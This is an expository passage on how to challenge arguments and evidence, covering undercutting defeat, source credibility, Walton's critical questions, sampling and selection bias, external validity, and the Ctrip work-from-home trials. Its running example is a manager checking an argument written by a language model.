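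That cannot be right. McGrath's explanation is that people should not infer a conclusion from a premise if they have reason to doubt that the premise supports it. The pollster's doubt is about the survey and the voters, so she need not think about her own mind. Mistakenly believing that the forecast rested on something else would not help her either.

Sturgeon could reply that the pollster must have a tacit view about where her forecast came from. Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, describes such commitments. Someone who comes to believe that it is ten o'clock by looking at a watch is committed to having formed the belief that way and to the watch being reliable, but need not be aware of either commitment. Sturgeon (2022), in *Rationality and Higher-order Awareness*, also allows that a believer's view that something indicates her belief is true may be only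 implicit. But if making an inference is enough to give someone the required view, everyone who makes an inference meets the requirement, so Pollock's account survives for inferences.

Perception is a harder case. McGrath agrees with Sturgeon that the milk taster's belief survives, because the taster moves directly from an experience to a belief without using a premise about the experience. By the same reasoning, if you simply see that an object is red, learning about the red light defeats your belief only if you also have a view about how you formed it. McGrath finds this surprising and takes it as a sign that perception involves more inference than many philosophers think.

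Others require less of the believer. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, points to small children and some animals, which seem to respond to reasons although they probably lack the concept of a belief. He rejects the argument that undercutting shows this concept to be necessary for rationality. A dog that runs to the door when the bell rings may learn to stay put when the ringing comes from the television. It seems to recognise an exception without having any view about its own beliefs, although it may only have learned to tell two sounds apart.

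Tiozzo (2024), in *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, suggests that the answer depends on what the defeater is supposed to defeat, since a belief can fail to be rational in more than one way. This helps with stated arguments. Once the model has written down its premises and conclusion, the manager can undercut the step between them without asking what the model or anyone else treats as the basis for the conclusion. Whether a successful attack should change a particular person's mind is a separate question. In one of Sturgeon's examples, Holmes and Watson have the same evidence that a butler is guilty, but Watson believes it because the butler is Scottish and he dislikes Scots. If a critic undercuts the evidence, Holmes loses the reason he was relying on, while Watson loses only a reason he could have given.

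## Challenging the source of cited evidence

Line 1 of the working-from-home argument reports a trial that neither the manager nor the model observed. Both rely on what Bloom and colleagues wrote about it. A critic can ask whether the source exists, whether Bloom and colleagues wrote what the model attributes to them, whether they were in a position to know, and whether they reported honestly. People tend to express all four doubts as "I don't trust your source", but the critic has to look in a different place to answer each question.

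### Four checks

The manager has to find a source to establish that it exists, because language models sometimes invent papers with convincing titles. If she cannot find the paper, line 1 has no support that she can use, but she has not shown that Ctrip's staff did no better at home. The paper may also be real, since some real papers are hard to find.

A document can also exist but not be genuine. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) discusses a statue of a Greek youth that the Getty Museum bought in 1985 and labels "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery". Its papers included a letter dated 1952, supposedly from the Swiss collector who had owned it, with a postcode that did not exist until 1972. This removed one reason to think the statue was ancient, but it did not prove the statue was a forgery, since a dealer might forge papers for a genuine antiquity to hide where it came from.

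To check a citation, the manager has to open the source at the right page. Bloom and colleagues attributed about nine percentage points of the 13% gain to people working more minutes per shift and about four to their taking more calls per minute. If the model had written that staff took 13% more calls per minute, it would have cited a real paper by real economists for something they did not find. She could discover this error without knowing economics or having an opinion of the economists.

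Whether the authors were in a position to know depends on their training and on what they could observe. In the case of the Getty statue, the geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of its dolomite surface. He believed that this took many centuries, and concluded that no forger could have made the statue. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same change in a laboratory. Margolis's finding therefore no longer ruled out a forger, though her result didn't call his competence or honesty into question.

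Honesty is the hardest of the four to check, because a skilled liar's report reads just like an honest one. The critic has to look outside the report, at the author's motives and past conduct, or at records the author did not control.

### Walton's scheme for expert opinion

Walton's work on expert opinion offers a longer list of questions. An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of argument, usually a defeasible one, and it comes with critical questions, which are standard questions that an argument of that form must be able to answer. In Walton's version, the scheme for expert opinion runs as follows:

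- Major premise: E is an expert in some subject, and the statement A belongs to that subject.
- Minor premise: E says that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

The table sorts its six critical questions among the four above.

| Walton's question | What the critic asks | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | Position to know |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Position to know |
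| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | What the source's author said |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | Honesty |
| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | None of the four |
| Backup evidence | Does E have evidence for the assertion? | Position to know |

None of the six critical questions is about whether the expert E exists. The scheme assumes it, although Walton says that one of the most common faults in everyday appeals to experts is that the speaker never names them. A critic who is told only that "experts say" something has nobody to ask about. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) includes questions that come closer to checking whether the source exists. In its example, someone says that sunscreen is unnecessary because a Dr Smith says so, and the listed replies include "What were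 the literal words of Dr. Smith?" and "Can his words be checked?"

The consistency question mainly concerns the expert's conclusion, not the source. In one of Walton's examples, an expert, Bob, asserts A and another expert, Bill, denies it. Bill's denial is a rebutting attack on Bob's conclusion and gives no information about Bob's training or honesty. Without further information, the two arguments cancel out. If a critic then shows that Bill has lied in the past, this undercuts the inference from Bill's denial to the conclusion that A is false. Bob's argument stands again, even though the critic has provided no new information about A itself.

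Walton also lists three narrower questions, about whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. He puts all three under expertise, which is odd for the first two because a biased or dishonest expert may know the subject well. Conscientiousness fits better, because an honest expert who neglected to examine the evidence was not in a position to know.

Some critics think the whole form of argument is too weak for these questions to help. Mizrahi argued in 2013 that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance, and that it is a fallacy to accept something because an expert said it. Walton replies that Mizrahi considered only the bare argument "E says that A, therefore A" and left out the questions that would separate good experts from bad ones. This reply is fair up to a point, because an average over all experts tells us little about those who have the right training and can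 show their evidence. But someone would have to measure whether experts who pass Walton's questions are right more often, since his examples cannot settle that.

### How much a report should change a belief

A small calculation clarifies the effect of discrediting a source. Suppose a claim's prior probability, before anyone reports on it, is 0.5. A source has probability r of knowing whether the claim is true, in which case it reports truthfully. Otherwise it guesses "true" or "false" with equal probability. The source reports that the claim is true.

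If the claim is true, the source says so whenever it knows the answer and half the time when it doesn't, which gives a probability of r + (1 − r)/2, or (1 + r)/2. If the claim is false, the source calls it true only by an unlucky guess, with probability (1 − r)/2. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that the claim is true after the report. For a prior p, it is

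p(1 + r) / [p(1 + r) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

When p is 0.5, this simplifies to (1 + r)/2. A source with r = 0.8 raises belief from 0.5 to 0.9, and one with r = 0.2 raises it only to 0.6. At r = 0, the source always guesses and belief stays at 0.5.

A critic who shows that a source was only guessing returns confidence in the claim to its level before the report. To lower it further, she would need evidence against the claim itself, or evidence that the source tends to report the opposite of what it knows.

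The claim's prior probability also matters. If the claim is surprising, with a prior of 0.1, a report from a source with r = 0.8 raises belief only to 0.5, and discrediting the source returns it to 0.1. The claim then looks very unlikely, but no more so than before anyone cited the source.

The calculation so far assumes that an ignorant source guesses fairly. A biased source might instead say "true" whenever it doesn't know. With a prior of 0.5, its favourable report raises belief to 1/(2 − r).

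| r | Belief after "true" from a fair guesser | Belief after "true" from a biased source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So bias weakens a favourable report, but the report is still substantial evidence if the source usually knows the answer. An unfavourable report from the same source is stronger evidence than one from a fair guesser. On these assumptions, the biased source says "false" only when it knows that the claim is false, so belief in the claim falls to zero. Real sources never behave this consistently, but people reason in much the same way when they give special weight to an admission that goes against the speaker's interests.

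### When an attack on a person is relevant

An attack on a person is relevant when the argument relies on that person's word. Watson, who dislikes Scots, accuses a Scottish butler. If he argues from fingerprints that anyone can examine, his dislike is irrelevant, and a critic who cites it as a reason to reject the argument commits the ad hominem fallacy. If he instead testifies that he saw the butler leave the study at midnight, the others have only his word for it, so his dislike is a reason to discount his testimony.

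Imagining the argument in an unsigned letter is one way to tell these cases apart. The argument from the fingerprints would be just as strong, but "I saw the butler" would be very weak evidence.

A critic can still go wrong when an argument relies on a person's testimony. The fault she points out has to bear on what the person knows or whether he is telling the truth about this subject, and Watson's untidiness bears on neither. Even a relevant fault would show only that Watson's testimony supports the accusation less than it seemed to, so the critic commits a fallacy if she concludes that the butler is innocent.

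Accusations of hypocrisy usually fail these tests. A doctor who smokes can still give a patient good reasons to stop, and the patient can read the studies himself. Her smoking is at least as likely to mean that she finds it hard to stop as that she doesn't believe her own advice.

Whether a source seems biased often depends on who is judging it. Walton cites interviews in which Haynes and colleagues asked Australian ministers, their advisers and civil servants how they chose researchers to consult. The interviewees wanted competence and integrity, and also "commitment to the policy reform agenda". An opponent of the reforms would cite that commitment as a reason to doubt the researcher.

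Challengers can also be too polite. Walton describes a halo effect around experts, which makes people reluctant to question them and makes anyone who does look presumptuous. A speaker can exploit this by treating a reasonable question about an expert's evidence as an insult to the expert.

### Impeaching a witness

Courts have had to turn these distinctions into rules because juries often have little evidence besides what witnesses say. Attacking a witness's credibility is called impeachment, and American lawyers commonly do it in five ways.

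Capacity concerns whether the witness could see, hear, remember or describe what happened. A witness who was drunk, or who watched a robbery from across a dark street without her glasses, may lack capacity even if she is sincere.

Bias covers any reason a witness has to favour one side, such as money, friendship or fear. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), Ehle testified that Abel had robbed a bank with him. Mills, a defence witness, said Ehle had told him in prison that he planned to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecution then recalled Ehle, who testified that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had to lie for one another. The Supreme Court allowed this testimony as proof of bias. It made Mills less credible but did not directly show who robbed the bank. Ehle belonged to the same gang and had his own reasons to please the prosecutors, so the jury could doubt him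 too.

A prior inconsistent statement is an earlier account that conflicts with a witness's testimony. Suppose a witness testifies that a car was red after telling the police it was blue. At least one statement is false, but the conflict does not show which one, or whether she lied or misremembered. American courts have traditionally let the jury use the earlier statement only to judge her credibility, not as evidence that the car was blue. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception if she gave the earlier statement under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing or deposition. A lawyer who has only the police interview can therefore use it to cast doubt on her testimony, but not to prove that the car was blue.

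A lawyer contradicts a witness by using other evidence to show that something she said is false. If a witness to a robbery says it was raining and the weather records show a dry night, the lawyer has refuted that statement and given the jury a reason to doubt the rest of her testimony. Courts limit how far a lawyer can pursue this on side issues, because a long dispute about the weather could distract the jury from the robbery.

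Character concerns whether the witness is generally truthful. The federal rules let other witnesses describe her reputation for truthfulness or give their own opinion of how truthful she is. The rules also admit convictions for crimes of dishonesty, such as perjury, with some limits on older ones. They do not let a lawyer argue that she is unreliable because she is rude or a bad mother. But they do allow many convictions for serious crimes that involve no lying, if the judge thinks them useful enough. It is hard to see why someone convicted of assault would be worse at judging a car's colour or more likely to lie about it.

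### Evidence challenges in debate

Competitive debaters work mostly from published sources, and their rules focus on whether the source exists and what its author wrote. The *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) of the National Speech & Debate Association, the largest organisation for school debating in the United States, defines "non-existent evidence" broadly. A debater commits this offence if the original does not contain the quoted material, if she paraphrases without an original to check against, or if she cannot or will not produce the source when asked, even if the source is real.

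Several other rules concern omitted or altered context:

- Distortion means adding or deleting words so as to change the author's conclusion significantly, for instance by deleting "not".
- Clipping means claiming to have read a marked passage in full after skipping parts of it.
- A straw argument is a view that an author describes in order to attack or characterise it, and a debater may not present it as the author's own.
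- Debaters may not insert ellipses that were not in the original text.

A debater who relies on a printed page must also be able to show the pages before and after it, which makes a misleading extract easier to catch. But the association also accepts published handbooks of debate evidence as original sources. An opponent who sees only the handbook cannot tell whether its compiler quoted the author fairly, although the rules hold the debater responsible for accuracy either way. NCFCA (2026), an American league for home-schooled students, requires debaters to present evidence consistently with its original context and to use sources the public can verify.

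A debater who uses clipping, straw arguments or ellipses loses the round, and one who uses distortion or non-existent evidence is normally disqualified from the tournament as well. A debater can also make a formal allegation of distortion, non-existent evidence or clipping during the round. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence, and the accuser loses if the allegation is unfounded. This penalty discourages reckless accusations, but it must also discourage some debaters who are right but unsure.

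Under National Speech & Debate Association rules, a debater's written citation must include the author's qualifications if the original source gives them, but she need not read them aloud. An opponent who thinks the author is unqualified or biased can say so without making a formal allegation, and the judge weighs the point like any other argument. It makes sense to treat qualifications differently from the accuracy of a quotation, because a judge can check a quotation against the original page in a few minutes, while two reasonable judges may disagree about whether an economist is qualified to write about family life.

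Textbooks teach debaters to make these arguments. In *Argumentation and Debate*, Freeley and Steinberg tell students to ask separately whether a source is competent, whether it is prejudiced and whether it is reliable. A student who finds that a quoted professor works for a tobacco company has an answer about prejudice but still has to look into the professor's competence.

A debater caught inventing a source loses, but her claim may still be true. The invention suggests that she had no real source, which is a weak sign that good evidence is scarce, but she may just have been lazy. For its 2026 national tournament, the National Speech & Debate Association has ruled that debaters should not cite generative AI as a source. They may use it to find articles, but they must be able to produce the original of anything they quote or paraphrase. The manager could apply the same rule to the model and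 ask for the original paper.

### The founder's interest in the Ctrip trial

If she asks for it, she will find that the trial exists and that the paper reports a 13% gain. She may also notice that one of the paper's authors, James Liang, co-founded and led Ctrip. Someone who wants to dismiss the result might look no further than that connection.

Liang's position gave him excellent access to the facts and a possible motive to distort them. The company kept the records of its employees' calls, so somebody there could have altered them. His co-authors were academic economists, but their honesty does not remove this worry, because they relied on the same records.

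It is less clear which result he would have wanted. A company can save on office space when its staff work from home, and a finding that they also work harder is good publicity. But Ctrip was deciding whether to let more of its staff work from home, and a false result could have led to an expensive mistake. An executive in that position has a strong reason to want the truth, at least in private.

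Some features of the trial make interference less likely. The researchers assigned volunteers to home or office by whether their birthdays fell on even or odd dates, which leaves little room to pick the best workers for the home group. They also reported that home workers were promoted less often than office workers who performed equally well, a result that advocates of the policy would not want. By the reasoning about biased sources, that admission deserves some weight, though less if a careful author might include an unwelcome result to make the welcome one more believable.

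The calculation gives only a rough guide, because nobody has measured r for this trial and a 13% gain is an estimate rather than a yes or a no. If the manager thinks the authors very probably knew the answer and reported it, Liang's interest should lower her confidence a little, as in the drop from 0.90 to 0.83. To justify a larger drop, she would need evidence that the interest had affected the work, such as employees missing from the data, a performance measure that changed halfway through, or call records that didn't match the published totals. If she found all of these, she would have good reason to ignore the trial, but she still wouldn't know whether the staff at Ctrip had worked better at home.

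## Challenging the sample and whether the evidence applies

If the manager trusts Bloom and colleagues, she can still challenge their sample by asking how many employees they observed and how those employees came to be in the trial. She could also accept everything they reported about Ctrip and ask whether it applies to programmers.

### Size

Suppose the model had cited a survey instead, in which 60% of programmers said they got more done at home. If the researchers drew n programmers at random and a proportion p of them said this, the margin of error is

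1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the proportion varies from one random sample to another. About 95% of random samples give a proportion within 1.96 standard errors of the population's true proportion.

| Programmers surveyed | Standard error | Margin of error | Range around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 19 points | 41% to 79% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 2 points | 58% to 62% |

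A survey with a hundred times as many people is only ten times as precise, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The size of the population hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a sample of 2,500 people is nearly as informative about a country as about a city.

A critic of the smaller survey can say that the true share might be below half, so the survey doesn't establish that most programmers get more done at home. But 60% is still the best single estimate she has, and the true share is about as likely to be above it as below it. Whether 25 people are too few also depends on what they said. If 23 of them had reported getting more done at home, the survey would be good evidence that most programmers do. A critic who objects that the survey only asked 25 people therefore needs to say which claim that is too few to support.

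### Selection

In 1936, the American magazine *The Literary Digest* posted about ten million mock ballots to predict the presidential election. It took most of the names from telephone directories and car registrations. Of the nearly 2.4 million people who replied, 55% chose the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41% chose President Roosevelt, who won with 61% of the vote. The margin-of-error formula gives about 0.06 of a percentage point for Roosevelt's 41%, but the poll underestimated his share by 20 points.

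The formula works only if the sample is random. Here the sample depended partly on wealth, since many of Roosevelt's supporters had neither a telephone nor a car. Replying was also voluntary, and Landon's supporters were keener to reply. The political scientist Peverill Squire (1988) examined a 1937 Gallup survey that had asked people about the *Digest*'s ballots, and concluded that both the mailing list and the replies favoured Landon. He found that the magazine would at least have named the right winner if everyone who received a ballot had returned it.

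Posting more ballots would not have helped. Suppose that Roosevelt led by 60 to 40 among the people who received a ballot, and that one in five of his supporters replied, compared with two in five of Landon's. Out of every 100 recipients, 12 would return a ballot for Roosevelt and 16 for Landon, which gives Roosevelt 43% of the replies. This matches his actual share of the replies that chose one of the two men. Another ten million ballots would produce 43% again, with an even smaller margin of error.

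A critic who objects to how a sample was selected needs to claim both that some group is over-represented and that this group differs in what the survey measures. If car owners had voted like everyone else, polling only car owners would not have skewed the *Digest*'s forecast. The magazine had used similar methods to name the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932. Someone who complained about its mailing lists in 1932 would have had a fair point about the method, even though that year's forecast was correct.

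A critic who knows how the over-represented group differs can often say which way the estimate is wrong, which she couldn't do if she knew only that the sample was small. A reader who knew in October 1936 that Landon's supporters were more likely to reply could have expected Roosevelt to do better than the poll's 41%.

### Who took part at Ctrip

Ctrip asked the 996 employees in the airfare and hotel departments of its Shanghai call centre whether they would like to work from home four days a week, and 503 said yes. They were more likely than the others to be married, to have children and to have long commutes. Only 249 of these volunteers qualified, because Ctrip required at least six months in the job, a broadband connection and a private room at home. For nine months, the home and office groups used the same equipment, took work from the same central server and had the same pay system.

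Arguers can easily exploit the word "randomised" here. Bloom and colleagues assigned the 249 volunteers to home or office at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike on average. That gives good reason to think that being at home caused the 13% gain. But the volunteers were not a random sample of the 996 staff, so random assignment doesn't show that the other three-quarters would have gained as much.

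For this to be a serious objection, the manager needs a reason to think that the others would have gained less, and the same paper contains one. After the nine months, Ctrip let the participants choose again, and more than half changed their minds. Two-thirds of the office group, all of whom had volunteered to work from home, decided to stay in the office, and many mentioned loneliness. Half of the home group went back to the office, especially those who had performed relatively badly at home. The gain from home working then rose to 22%, mainly because the people still at home were the ones it suited.

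So the effect varied a good deal between people, and people had some idea, at least after trying it, of whether home working suited them. The 493 who had never wanted to work from home would probably have gained less than the full 13%. But this is a guess, because nobody tested them at home, and the volunteers' change of mind suggests that first impressions were a poor guide.

The researchers also checked whether the office group had worked less hard out of disappointment at losing the draw. They compared it with similar staff at Ctrip's other call centre, in Nan Tong, and saw no drop in performance. Employees who quit could also have skewed the result, since a trial can only measure the people who remain. The researchers concluded that these departures had probably made the gain look smaller than it was, which would happen if the office group's weakest workers were the ones who quit.

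The importance of the complaint about volunteers depends on the manager's policy. If she plans to send every programmer home, the trial studied the wrong people, because some of her staff would be going unwillingly. If she plans to let programmers choose, volunteers are the people she needs to know about, and the complaint is much weaker. Line 3 of the model's argument is about "our software staff" in general, so the complaint counts against it.

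### The parachute trial

A sample can represent its population perfectly and still be irrelevant to the claim at issue. The standard illustration is a joke from the *BMJ*'s 2018 Christmas issue. Two researchers had pointed out in the same journal in 2003 that nobody had ever tested parachutes in a randomised trial. According to Scientific American, they suggested that the "most radical protagonists" of evidence-based medicine should organise one and take part in it themselves.

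In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues reported a trial in which people jumped with either a parachute or an empty backpack. They first asked fellow passengers on aircraft whether they would jump at the current height and speed. According to the medical blog First10EM, they later also invited members of the research team, friends and family. They screened 92 people and enrolled 23. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury.

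Participants in the parachute trial by Yeh and colleagues jumped from parked aircraft. A summary in ENTtoday gives the mean height of these aircraft as 0.6 metres and their mean speed as zero. The people who did not take part had been travelling at a mean height of 9,146 metres and a mean speed of 800 km/h. Yeh and colleagues recommended "cautious extrapolation to high altitude jumps".

A critic of the parachute trial should object that parachutes protect people from long falls, and nobody in the trial fell far. The sample of 23 people was also small. With about a dozen in each group and no injuries, the figures alone cannot rule out an injury risk of roughly one in five. But if 23,000 people had jumped from parked aircraft, the estimate would be far more precise and we would still learn nothing about jumping at 9,000 metres.

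To say this, she needs knowledge from outside the trial, because everyone jumped from about the same height, so the results cannot show that height matters. Everybody already has that knowledge about parachutes, but in medicine and management a critic often has to find it.

The joke also illustrates a real problem with selection. People who thought they needed a parachute refused to risk jumping without one, so the trial could enrol only people who didn't need one. Similarly, when doctors keep their sickest patients out of a trial because they are already convinced that the treatment works, the patients who remain may be those with the least to gain.

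Medical researchers often call applicability "external validity." *To whom do the results of the multicenter, randomized, controlled INSECT trial apply?* defines it as the extent to which a trial's results apply to patients treated in general practice. This paper on a German surgical trial also notes that the surgeons had volunteered, which critics tend to forget. They were probably more motivated than most surgeons, so an ordinary patient with an ordinary surgeon might do less well, even if she closely resembled the patients in the trial.

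### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and her co-author Jeremy Hardie set out what an arguer has to add to a trial before it supports a prediction about somewhere else. A good trial shows that a policy worked there, for at least some of the people in it. To conclude that it will work here, the arguer also needs to know:

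- that the policy can play the same causal role here as it did there;
- that the support factors it needs are present here.

A support factor is anything that a cause needs in order to have its effect, as a match needs oxygen to start a fire.

Their best-known example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed their children and provided extra food. Malnutrition there fell. A programme on the same model in Bangladesh achieved little. Part of the explanation was that many of the Bangladeshi mothers had little control over what their children ate, because the husband did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what.

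Cartwright and Hardie argue that "teach the mothers" correctly described what worked in Tamil Nadu but was too specific to carry over to Bangladesh, whereas "teach whoever controls the food" might have carried over. The more general description is harder to apply, because someone has to find out who controls the food in each new place. In the Ctrip trial, "working at home" may also be too specific. If what helped was a quiet place to work, the nearest quiet place for some programmers may be the office.

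A simplified version of Cartwright's algebra shows how a sound trial can mislead. Let yᵢ be the output of employee i. Let xᵢ be 1 if she works from home and 0 if she works in the office, and let zᵢ stand for everything else that affects her output. Then

yᵢ = bᵢxᵢ + zᵢ.

Here bᵢ is the amount that working from home adds to her output, and this amount depends on her support factors. Random assignment makes zᵢ about equal, on average, in the two groups, so the difference between the groups' average outputs estimates the average bᵢ. At Ctrip, that average was 13% of output, but only for 249 volunteers who all had a private room.

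Now suppose, purely for illustration, that home working adds 13% for anyone with a private room and takes away 5% from anyone without one. If a share s of the staff have a private room, the average effect in per cent is

13s − 5(1 − s) = 18s − 5.

At Ctrip, every employee in the trial had a private room (s = 1), and the effect was 13%. If only a fifth of the manager's programmers have one, the effect is −1.4%. The policy would fail at her firm because she employs a different mix of people, even though the trial would be right about Ctrip and each kind of employee would respond the same way in both firms.

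Some of the manager's programmers in small shared flats may have a room to themselves, but many would probably not have qualified for the trial. So she can use her survey not only against line 2 but also to argue that the result in line 1 comes from people with better conditions than her staff have.

A critic has to name a difference and give some reason to think that it changes bᵢ. Listing differences isn't enough, because Ctrip's staff spoke Chinese and sold hotel rooms, and every other workplace differs from theirs in thousands of ways. Bloom and colleagues suggest a relevant difference in the theory of home working that opens their analysis, which is that tasks requiring concentration may go better at home, while tasks involving teamwork may go better in the office. They also say that their performance result applies directly only to jobs like those at the call centre, where about half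 of the employees' pay depended on their performance. So the model cited Bloom and colleagues for a conclusion about programmers that they had carefully avoided drawing.

### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose the manager wants to predict how well Priya, a programmer who has just had a baby, will work from home. Priya belongs to the classes of employees, programmers and people with a baby in the house, and home working may suit a different proportion of each. Any person belongs to countless classes, and we can't tell from the statistics alone which one to use. This is the reference-class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866.

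Choosing the class that describes Priya most fully increases the margin of error, because fewer of the people surveyed belong to it. If a survey of 2,500 employees finds that 60% get more done at home, the margin is 2 points. If only 25 of those employees are programmers with babies, the margin for that group is about 19 points. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule doesn't settle which class to use when there are good figures for programmers and for new parents, but none for people who are both.

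A drug case shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of comparison group. In 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York caught Charles Shonubi with 427 grams of heroin in his stomach. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on how much he had carried in total. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, estimated the total from what customs had seized from other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport during the same period. The court of appeals rejected this estimate and required evidence specific to Shonubi. Philosophers who have written about the case point out that he also belonged to another group, toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, whose members typically carry no heroin.

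Toll collectors were the wrong comparison because their job has no effect on how much heroin a smuggler swallows, whereas the capacity of a human stomach limits it. *Recreational Skydiving*, a review of injuries in the sport, gives the same kind of causal reason for its own choice of class. It leaves out military jumps, even though good accident statistics exist for them, because soldiers usually jump from lower altitudes, in worse weather and with round parachutes that a fixed line opens for them. Each of these differences could plausibly affect how often people get hurt. A critic who wants to replace one class with another should be able to give a reason of this kind, because otherwise she may just have picked the class whose number she likes.

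### The second trial at Ctrip

The best answer to a complaint that evidence doesn't apply to a group is often a new trial on that group. Ctrip, by then part of Trip.com Group, ran one in 2021 and 2022. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) reported it in *Nature* under the title *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*. The trial covered 1,612 graduate employees in jobs such as software engineering, marketing and finance, including many who had not volunteered. For six months, those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came to the office five days a week.

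Resignations fell by a third in the group that could work from home. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in performance reviews over the following two years, in promotions, or in how much code the software engineers wrote.

The two trials support different attacks on the model's argument. A critic can attack the call-centre trial's evidence on the grounds that everyone in the sample had volunteered. A critic can also question whether the evidence applies to programmers, because the participants answered telephones, had private rooms and earned performance pay. Neither attack gives the manager a reason to think that programmers would do no better at home.

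In the hybrid trial, software engineers wrote about the same amount of code whether or not they could work from home two days a week. This is some evidence that her software staff would be no more productive at home, so citing it is a rebutting attack on line 3. It also makes her undercutting attack more plausible. She had argued that a gain among people who take calls alone doesn't show that people who work in teams would gain too, and the same firm found no gain among people who work in teams.

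Both uses have weaknesses. The engineers worked at home two days a week, compared with four at the call centre, so any effect might have been too small to detect. The researchers also measured performance differently. A call centre can count calls, while a performance review is one manager's opinion and lines of code are a notoriously poor measure of a programmer's work. The trials differed in so many ways that nobody can attribute the difference in results to the type of job. The model could fairly reply that a result about two days a week does not apply to a policy of five, which would also be an applicability attack.

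The hybrid trial also tested a prediction from the first paper, where Bloom and colleagues had limited the performance result to similar jobs but said that the results on resignations and promotions probably applied more widely. At the call centre, resignations had halved, and home workers had been about half as likely to be promoted as equally good performers in the office. Nine years later, the effect on resignations reappeared in very different jobs, but the effect on promotions did not.

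### How medicine grades evidence

Doctors and judges have to deal with complaints like these so often that they use standard checklists. The main one in medicine is GRADE, which stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Panels that write treatment guidelines use it to rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for any of five reasons:

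- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for instance by losing track of many patients.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, the treatment, the comparison or the outcome differ from those the panel is asking about.
- Imprecision: the studies are too small to tell a worthwhile effect from a negligible or harmful one.
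- Publication bias: researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

In GRADE, complaints about sample size fall under imprecision, and complaints about applicability fall under indirectness. Complaints about selection can fall under indirectness or risk of bias. If a trial enrols only volunteers and the guideline is for everyone, GRADE treats this as indirectness. If more patients drop out of one group than the other, it is a risk of bias. The distinction is useful because a trial of volunteers can still be right about the volunteers, whereas uneven dropout can make a trial wrong even about its own participants.

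A panel assessing the claim that programmers would be more productive at home would start by rating the certainty of the call-centre trial's evidence as high. It would then lower the rating for indirectness, probably by two levels to low, because the people, the work and the measure of output all differ. The estimate of 13% would stay the same, but the panel would be less confident that it holds for programmers. Using the same procedure, the panel would lower the parachute trial's rating for both indirectness and imprecision.

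GRADE also allows a panel to raise the rating of observational evidence, especially when the effect is very large. Nobody needs a trial to know that parachutes work, because nearly everyone who falls from a great height without one dies and nearly everyone who jumps with one lives. "Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge: systematic review of randomised controlled trials" (2003) mocked people who demanded randomised trials for everything, and this part of GRADE largely meets that objection.

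### Fit and the analytical gap

American federal courts have a similar list in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses. The list grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two families claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to check that expert evidence is reliable and fits the dispute before a jury hears it. In the Court's example of fit, an expert on the phases of the moon can help establish whether a night was dark, but not whether a man was likely to behave irrationally that night, unless there is good scientific support for a link between the moon and behaviour. The expert's account of the moon may be equally accurate in both cases.

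In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts testified that exposure to chemicals called PCBs had contributed to an electrician's lung cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony, for reasons that cover most of the challenges in this section. Some of the evidence came from infant mice that had been injected with massive doses and developed a different type of cancer. A study of workers at an Illinois plant found slightly more lung cancer deaths than expected, but the excess could have been due to chance. A Norwegian study did not mention PCBs at all. People in a Japanese study had swallowed toxic rice oil and been exposed to other possible carcinogens. The Court decided that the "analytical gap" between the data and the experts' opinion was too great, and that a judge need not accept an expert's claim that the data support an opinion when the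 expert's own assertion is the only link between them.

The current rule requires the party offering an expert to show that four things are more likely true than not. The table lists them beside the grounds in GRADE, which they match only loosely.

| Rule 702 requirement | Closest ground in GRADE | A complaint about the Ctrip evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge | Indirectness | The trial was about call-centre staff |
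| Sufficient facts or data | Imprecision | One trial with 249 people |
| Reliable principles and methods | Risk of bias | Someone at the company could have altered the records |
| Reliable application of the methods to the case | Indirectness | The step from calls to code needs a justification |

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the words "more likely than not" were added to the rule in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury. These courts had treated a doubtful basis as a reason to give an opinion less weight, when the rule made it a reason to exclude the opinion.

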